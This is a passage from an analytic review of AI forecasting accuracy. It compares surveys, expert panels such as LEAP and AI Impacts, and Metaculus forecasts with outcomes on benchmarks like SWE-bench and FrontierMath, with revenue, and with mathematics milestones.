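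The early group's median for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low, and the later group's was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other. With fewer early respondents, it would have been further off.

The later group had seen the record jump by 22 points and expected it to rise by roughly another 26 in 2025, but it rose by about 17. Part of this apparent slowdown arises because OpenAI reported the starting score of 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the outcome. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%. Measured from that score, the gain in 2025 was 22 points, so the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores may explain about half of the later group's error.

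OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and a software engineer can't usually check five attempts against hidden tests. Under the survey's rules, the record rose from 55% to 62% that December. The organisers updated the figures shown to respondents several weeks after the survey opened, and some still based their forecasts on 55%.

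### The miss on Cybench

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Only a few dozen people gave reasons for their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two common mistakes in those reasons. Some respondents wrote that the tasks looked very hard, without extending the existing trend or explaining what score the difficulty implied. The tasks do look hard, and the one that took longest to solve took the first professional team almost 25 hours. But the problems in MATH also looked hard in 2021, and on both benchmarks, how hard the problems looked was a poor guide to how soon models would solve them.

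Many respondents also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic published its results, and Cotra notes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 had the winning score, completing 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 Cybench tasks it was given in all ten attempts. Anthropic limited access to the model because of its hacking ability but still published the score. Respondents had correctly predicted that such abilities would make a company cautious, but they expected the caution to take a different form.

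A third cause was an out-of-date starting value in the survey. The organisers gave the record as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent predicted a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Respondents might not have raised their forecasts by the full 10 points, but the outdated value probably contributed as much to the error as either of the mistakes in their reasoning.

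### The plateau on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high, and AI 2027 also forecast too high a score. Respondents argued that coding suited the new reasoning models and that companies were working hard to raise this score. They also pointed out that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI agreed with all these arguments and found it slightly puzzling that the score was not closer to 90%.

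There were at least three possible explanations, and each predicted that scores would flatten out below 100%:

- If some of the tests are wrong, no honest solution can pass them, and scores should stop at a ceiling.
- If models saw some of the solutions during training, which researchers call contamination, scores would rise quickly on the problems they remembered and slowly on the rest.
- If the remaining problems are simply harder, scores should start to rise again when a better model comes out.

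These possibilities lead to very different forecasts for the following year, but a forecaster who sees only the record score can't tell them apart. Epoch AI doubted that bad tests were holding scores at 80%. Earlier analyses had put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reached a different conclusion that February. The record had risen by only 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

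That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record, so the plateau looked like saturation.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter missing from the problem description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

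The plateau then ended, with Anthropic reporting 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July. At 96%, a model fails about 20 problems, so Opus 5 must have passed at least about 62 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the answers.

Anthropic tested the second possibility on Mythos Preview. It used another model to compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised, then recalculated the scores without the problems whose solutions looked memorised. Removing them reduced Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement. But the check looks for signs such as copied code and comments, so it could miss cases where a model has memorised one hidden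 requirement and writes the rest itself, as GPT-5.2 appears to have done.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose as well, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which suggests that models were getting better at this kind of work. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too, and withdrew the recommendation to use it. Some of the broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix can pass, so the audit doesn't imply that scores are capped at 70%.

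The way a tester runs the benchmark also affects the score. *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools it gives to models and changed its limits on how much text they can process. Key models scored significantly higher when Epoch AI retested them. An apparent plateau in capability can therefore come partly from an old test set-up.

Faulty tests probably slowed progress in late 2025 by making many of the remaining problems harder than they should have been, but they did not stop it. A forecaster who read the February audit and treated 83.6% as a ceiling would have been 10 points too low within a few months. The survey's forecast of 88% looked too optimistic at the end of 2025 but came true by April.

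### Revenue, risk and public concern

Respondents were much less accurate about revenue. They forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning a recent month's revenue times twelve. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

As with Cybench, the survey's starting value was out of date. It gave revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated starting value accounts for around 40% of the miss, and the rest is because revenue grew by a factor of almost five.

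The question was also easy to misread. Cotra, who came third in the survey, at first took it to mean total revenue for 2025, which was close to Cotra's prediction of $17 billion. The misreading did not affect the prediction, because Cotra had calculated it by multiplying the survey's starting value. Most other respondents who explained their method seem to have done much the same.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The median forecasts therefore have an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

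Most of the error comes from the weapons question, where respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. But OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Without that question, the average score is 0.14. OpenAI dropped its persuasion rating, so nobody could resolve the fourth question.

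Forecasters correctly predicted that public concern about computers and technology would rise, but they expected a rise several times larger than the actual one. When Gallup, a polling company, asked Americans in late 2024 to name the country's most important problem, about 0.4% named computers or technology. Forecasters expected 2% a year later, and the result was about 0.6%.

### Short and long timelines

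People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The first group averaged −0.01 on the benchmark questions and the second averaged 0.06, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would still appear 39% of the time.

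The AI Futures Project wrote that, since respondents had been about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put the world on track for their median date of 2030. But people who expected later dates scored equally well, so they could make the same argument for theirs. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, largely because he puts less weight on benchmarks as a sign of progress towards it.

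Members of the AI Futures Project did well overall. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They were better than most at forecasting Cybench and public concern. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected faster progress than occurred.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The organisers ran a second survey in January 2026, asking for forecasts to the end of the year. It again covered benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and added questions about uplift, which is how much AI speeds up people's work.

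Cotra published a separate set of forecasts on 14 January. The table compares three of them with the latest figures.

| Measure | Level in January | Median forecast for December | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 27 hours (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 (November) |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | Anthropic alone: about $65 billion (September) |

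The index forecast extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year. The record score passed the forecast weeks early, though Epoch AI changed its method in early November. Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that the three companies' combined revenue would be less than $60 billion, and Anthropic's revenue alone had passed that amount by September.

In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra decided that the original time-horizon forecast was much too low and guessed a new figure of over 100 hours by December. At the latest doubling rate, METR's November figure would reach only about 35 hours by the end of the year, which is still within Cotra's original likely range.

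The January forecast currently looks better than the revision, but Cotra had good reasons to revise it. Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a programmer weeks or months. METR's November figure comes from a different set of tasks, so we may never get a fair test of a forecast about tasks like the old ones.

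Other forecasters were too cautious even in spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected an 80% time horizon of about 3.5 hours by December. Mythos Preview had nearly reached that level before the survey closed.

Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance each and the other five about a 20% chance each. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed the list on 13 August.

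| Area | 80% forecast | Status in August | 20% forecast | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
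| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of completed tasks isn't enough to confirm this. August 13 was about 60% of the way from the forecast to the deadline. If each task's chance of completion were spread evenly over that period, AI should have completed about three of the ten by then. It had completed between two and four, depending on how the doubtful cases are counted. But AI improves during the year, so it should complete more of the tasks late in the year than early, in which case three or four by August would be ahead of schedule.

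Cotra had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to do better on those. The wedding was the clearest failure. It requires weeks of dealing with caterers and other suppliers, and Cotra thought AI agents were still too unreliable for that, even though offering the service could make plenty of money.

AI did much better in mathematics than forecast. In July, several systems got perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad. Claude Opus 5 solved all six problems in each of four attempts without tools, according to a panel of AI judges, and human experts gave full marks to the six solutions they checked. The 20% forecast is harder to judge. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write a publishable paper. AI has solved many open problems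 since then, so any remaining doubt about that forecast is about whether agents can write up their results well enough to publish.

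## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

The one-year surveys drew people who already followed AI forecasting. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead surveys people who publish AI research, whether or not they are interested in forecasting. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for 2024. Most of the questions have stayed the same, so the answers show how researchers' expectations have changed.

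For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI research venues in 2022, and 15% of those it reached replied. It first offered payment to about 1,000 people and none to another 1,000, then compared the response rates and decided to pay everyone $50.

The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so people worried about AI risk had no special reason to answer. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected human-level AI sooner. A representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

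### How wording changes the date

The main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

A separate group answered a similar question about occupations instead of tasks. The table shows the median raw answers from 2023, which come from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

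| Machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

The two answers in the first row should agree, but people who were asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, while those who were asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%. Their median reached 50% only for a period of 40 years, so asking for a probability instead of a date doubled the forecast time to a 50% chance.

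The date respondents gave for machines being able to do every occupation was 50 years later than the date they gave for every task. These answers are inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same pattern in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and could not explain it. People who got the occupation question had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have imagined companies actually replacing their workers, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

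### From three numbers to one curve

AI Impacts turns these answers into a single date in three steps. It fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, giving the probability F(t) that the machines will exist by year t. It then averages the curves,

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. For 2023, that was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

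The fitted curves come from the gamma family, which has two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer, and the combined result hardly changed.

The method of averaging matters more. If five people give probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% for 2040, the mean is 33% but the median is 10%. A few confident respondents raise the mean curve in the early years, and a few sceptics hold it down in the later ones. When Adamczewski took medians and pooled the two questions, the 50% date became 2073, 26 years later than the figure most news coverage had used. Much of that difference comes from including the occupation answers, and Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was the better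 choice.

### How far the dates moved

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in another survey 14 months later. The corresponding date for every occupation fell from 2164 to 2116 over the same 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A large revision after surprising news is reasonable, but it is odd that respondents revised their forecasts for specific tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. If researchers had based their date for human-level AI on their expectations about particular abilities, the two should have changed by more similar amounts.

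The surveys also contain a little evidence that researchers noticed acceleration as it happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 65% of respondents in 2016 thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, while 11% thought it had been slower. Most respondents in 2023 also thought progress in their area had sped up. However, the date respondents predicted for human-level AI was almost the same in 2022 as in 2016.

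Researchers' views on what would follow human-level AI changed even less. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, perhaps tenfold, within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

### Checking the milestones

AI Impacts counts a milestone as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Milestones are therefore somewhat more likely to be met before the forecast date than if they had to be actually achieved. The dates below are those by which respondents gave a milestone a 50% chance of being feasible.

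| Milestone | Survey | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | GPT-4 could by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | About 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Probably feasible by early 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |

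The verdict on the payment website is inferred from what AI agents had built by early 2026, including harder projects such as a web browser and a compiler. Robots could not fold laundry at that speed in 2022, and respondents in 2023 still expected the skill to arrive within the next ten years. Researchers expected progress too late in writing, programming and mathematics and too early in at least one robotics task, so a single correction, such as halving every waiting time, would not have fixed their forecasts.

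### Mathematics

According to Todd, researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054, a few years later than the date from the 2023 survey. The two figures may summarise the answers differently, but there is no sign that the first reasoning models, released in autumn 2024, made researchers expect this milestone sooner.

The milestone came 21 months later, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for over 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down in finite time, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. The agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

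The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 agents. 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026) gives more of the steps. OpenAI began training the model only on 28 August, and tried it on the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. About 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved its other agents onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours checking the finished proof line by line in Lean, a computer proof checker.

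The computing bill was about $10 million. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise, and that OpenAI will not seek the prize.

On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to many open problems, and in November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

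The results came earlier than expected, and progress also sped up. The October announcement came only four weeks after the Navier–Stokes one, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by then.

The October announcement surprised mathematicians too, even after Navier–Stokes. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), published on the website Proofs and Prompts, collects their responses. Tim Santens had regarded one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two very different problems. He called those solutions "deeply creative". People who were not surprised may have been less likely to write in, but the respondents were specialists who knew how hard the problems were.

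A median date of 2054 still left some chance of an early solution. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over 29 years would mean about 2.4% a year, or 4% over the 21 months the solution took. This conversion is rough, because respondents presumably expected the yearly chance to grow as AI improved, which would make their probability for 2026 even lower.

Around the end of 2024, the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* stood at 40%. This is much higher than the researchers' 2.4% a year for AI, but the two forecasts are compatible because the Metaculus question had no date and human progress was slow. People had solved only one of the seven problems since 2000, or about 4.2% a year if one treats that as a steady rate. Combining the two rates gives AI a 2.4 / (2.4 + 4.2) = 36% chance of being first.

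The researchers may have erred because they saw a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. Todd made that mistake, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Todd also did not expect scores on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, to rise so fast. The first error made the second worse, because anyone who assumed a large gap would have given little weight to rising FrontierMath scores as a warning.

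### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts surveys sample different researchers each time, and most of their questions will take decades to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 to track the same people over time and check their forecasts sooner. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute sends out a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month, and participants explain their forecasts in writing.

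Many questions cover several dates, such as 2026, 2030 and 2040, so the early results can help show whose later forecasts deserve attention. Panellists also state how uncertain they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. A median can hide much of that disagreement. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, but a quarter of the experts gave it at least 50% and another quarter gave it no more than about 10%.

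Some of the panel's forecasts already have outcomes. The table also includes figures from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% by early 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% (most panellists) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 h 6 min by May 2026 |
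| Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% chance (median expert) | September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

All six forecasts look too low, partly because of when they were checked. A forecast can be proved too low months before its deadline, if a record passes it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline arrives. Early results will therefore be mostly underestimates even if the panel has no bias. The forecast about work is the only one in the table whose date has passed, and it was moderately too low. Most panellists correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

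Most panellists expected a FrontierMath score below 32% at the end of 2026, but the record had passed that by the end of 2025, and timing doesn't explain the error. The volunteers who answered AI Digest's survey gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The panel had better credentials but was further off, though it was forecasting a year further ahead. Many of the volunteers also answered just after o3's jump to 24%, and the organisers gave them a recent record score to start from.

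The Millennium forecast was poor, but better than the AI Impacts one. The experts' median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, which implies a 50% chance by around 2037, about 17 years sooner than the researchers expected in December 2024. The panel's question was easier because it also counted substantial help from AI. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, 10% for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81.

### Fifteen coding problems

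One of the expert panel's clearest misses was on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

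A reader replied that the hard section had only 15 problems. When the panellists made their forecasts, the four best models had each solved one (7%), but together they had solved three (20%). GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), including the three that those models had already solved. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the jump from 7% to 33% suggested.

The objection is a good one. With five correct answers out of 15, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' 14%. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. The question was also about the record score, which benefits from luck. If ten such models each took an independent test of 15 problems, there would be a 39% chance that at least one scored 33% or more. Real models tend to succeed on the same problems,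 so the true chance would be lower, but a forecaster should still expect the record on a short test to exceed the best model's real ability.

This weakens the case that experts misjudged AI's programming ability. The forecast was still wrong, because the institute asked about the recorded score and will settle the question at 33% or higher. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

### A slowdown in the time-horizon forecasts

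The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while Todd forecast 6 hours. The median forecast implies 1.2 doublings in about eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's original long-run trend. By the time of the survey, METR's measurements had pointed to a faster trend for over a year. At the estimated rate for 2025, one doubling every 135 days, the horizon would have reached about 5.6 hours by the end of the year.

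The second question was when the horizon would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings. The experts allowed eight months for the first 1.2 doublings and three to four years for the next. Their medians imply that the trend would almost immediately slow to about a quarter of its speed or less.

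Few panellists may have intended to forecast a sharp slowdown. The two medians can come from different people, and someone thinking about a distant date may add time for setbacks. But anyone who planned around the 2030 figure would be relying on such a forecast while the measured trend was speeding up.

### The scenario question

Many readers, and probably many panellists, misunderstood the question behind the most quoted result from the panel's first report. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

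The institute had asked the panellists a different question, namely what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. A footnote in the report described a third question, about the probability that panellists would choose it. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and titotal, a writer on the forum, then explained it.

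The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability p, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it anyway if it does not. The expected share is then

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

A panellist with p = 23% should answer 36%, and 23% is the right answer only for a panellist with p = 4%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, under which the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under absolute error, a panellist with p = 23% should answer 20%, the share in the more likely case.

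Hardly anyone would work out what the question was asking partway through a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many people answered the question as written, so no formula can recover what the panel believed from the answers.

The institute corrected the report but defended the design. It argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a question about the panel's votes will have a definite answer. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that such a question can reward a stubborn panellist for predicting colleagues' views accurately. titotal agreed that questions need to be scorable, but proposed also asking panellists for their own probabilities. This would have added one question and given readers the probabilities they thought the report already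 contained.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panellists who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had no scenario to choose, and the ambitious starting point may have led others to raise their forecasts.

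### How panellists changed their minds

In the eighth wave, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would matter by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (technology of the century), and agriculture is at level 9.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
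|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The same people answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. The rise was small, given that AI had exceeded most of the panel's benchmark forecasts in those nine months. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. But benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about AI's effect on society, and most panellists had been right that the economy would change little in the short run. Someone who gave weight to both the benchmark results and the economy could reasonably have moved only slightly.

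Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the AI experts and had been less accurate. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their forecast for the eight-hour time horizon was two years earlier than the experts', and their forecast for artificial general intelligence was three years earlier, in 2047 instead of 2050.

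Those last two dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, which both groups considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

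## Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus and prediction markets keep questions open for months or years, so anyone can see how a forecast changed as news arrived. Surveys and expert panels record what people think at one moment.

### How many opinions become one number

Metaculus describes two formulas for combining the probabilities its users state. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then extremises the result, moving it further from 50%. It does this because people often hold different pieces of evidence. If five people each have a separate reason to say 70%, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than that. One way to extremise is to multiply the log-odds by a constant, and a constant of 1.5 turns 70% into 78%.

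A prediction market's forecast is its current price, and people who stake more have more influence on it. If 99 people think an event is 20% likely and one thinks it is 60% likely, the median forecast is 20%. In a market, the dissenter can push the price to 60% with enough money, and it will stay there until others bet against it. This improves the forecast when the dissenter knows something the others don't, but can make it worse when nobody else is paying attention.

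Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money. Manifold mainly uses play money, called mana, and lets any user write a question. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, though some tournaments pay prizes. They have less reason than traders to react to news within minutes.

### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus came first in Steinhardt's ranking on MATH and MMLU, but its wider record on AI is mixed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from the site, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) used the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 to look for bias.

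Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed and noted the percentile at which the result fell. If a crowd is unbiased and calibrated, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of its distributions. The 69 results together were consistent with that, but the separate subjects were not:

| Subject | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
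| Computing hardware | Too high |
| Number of AI papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. For example, if benchmark results fell at the 65th percentile of the crowd's forecasts on average and an equal number of hardware results fell at the 35th, the overall average would be the 50th and the crowd would look unbiased.

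Prieto had doubts that the world responds to AI more slowly than people expect, even if AI itself improves faster. Some hardware questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and sometimes lack the chips used for AI. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference dates. The benchmark result is more relevant, and it agrees with the Hypermind misses of 2022, although the two cover overlapping years and so may share a cause.

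The forecasts were also not very accurate. Prieto used a log score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the actual result and zero when it treats every value in the range as equally likely. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions across the whole site. About 70% scored above zero. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high, with more results below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, four times as many results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

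Other studies found similar accuracy but not the same bias. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021) found weak evidence that the crowd had overestimated progress. It used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, when the typical question in the site's specialist AI section had only 12 predictions. Metaculus's own 2023 study of 152 AI questions reported a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no ones, which is better than chance but worse than the site's average on all subjects.

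None of these studies systematically tests how well forecasters predict turning points. They don't separate the questions on which a trend changed from those on which it continued, and they end before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is more recent, but it grades forecasts from AI Digest's survey, not from a platform or a market. The best evidence on how crowds react to a change is the forecast history of individual questions.

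### The Christiano–Yudkowsky wager

Forecasters have long tried to predict when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each.

In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and looked for a near-term prediction they disagreed on. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

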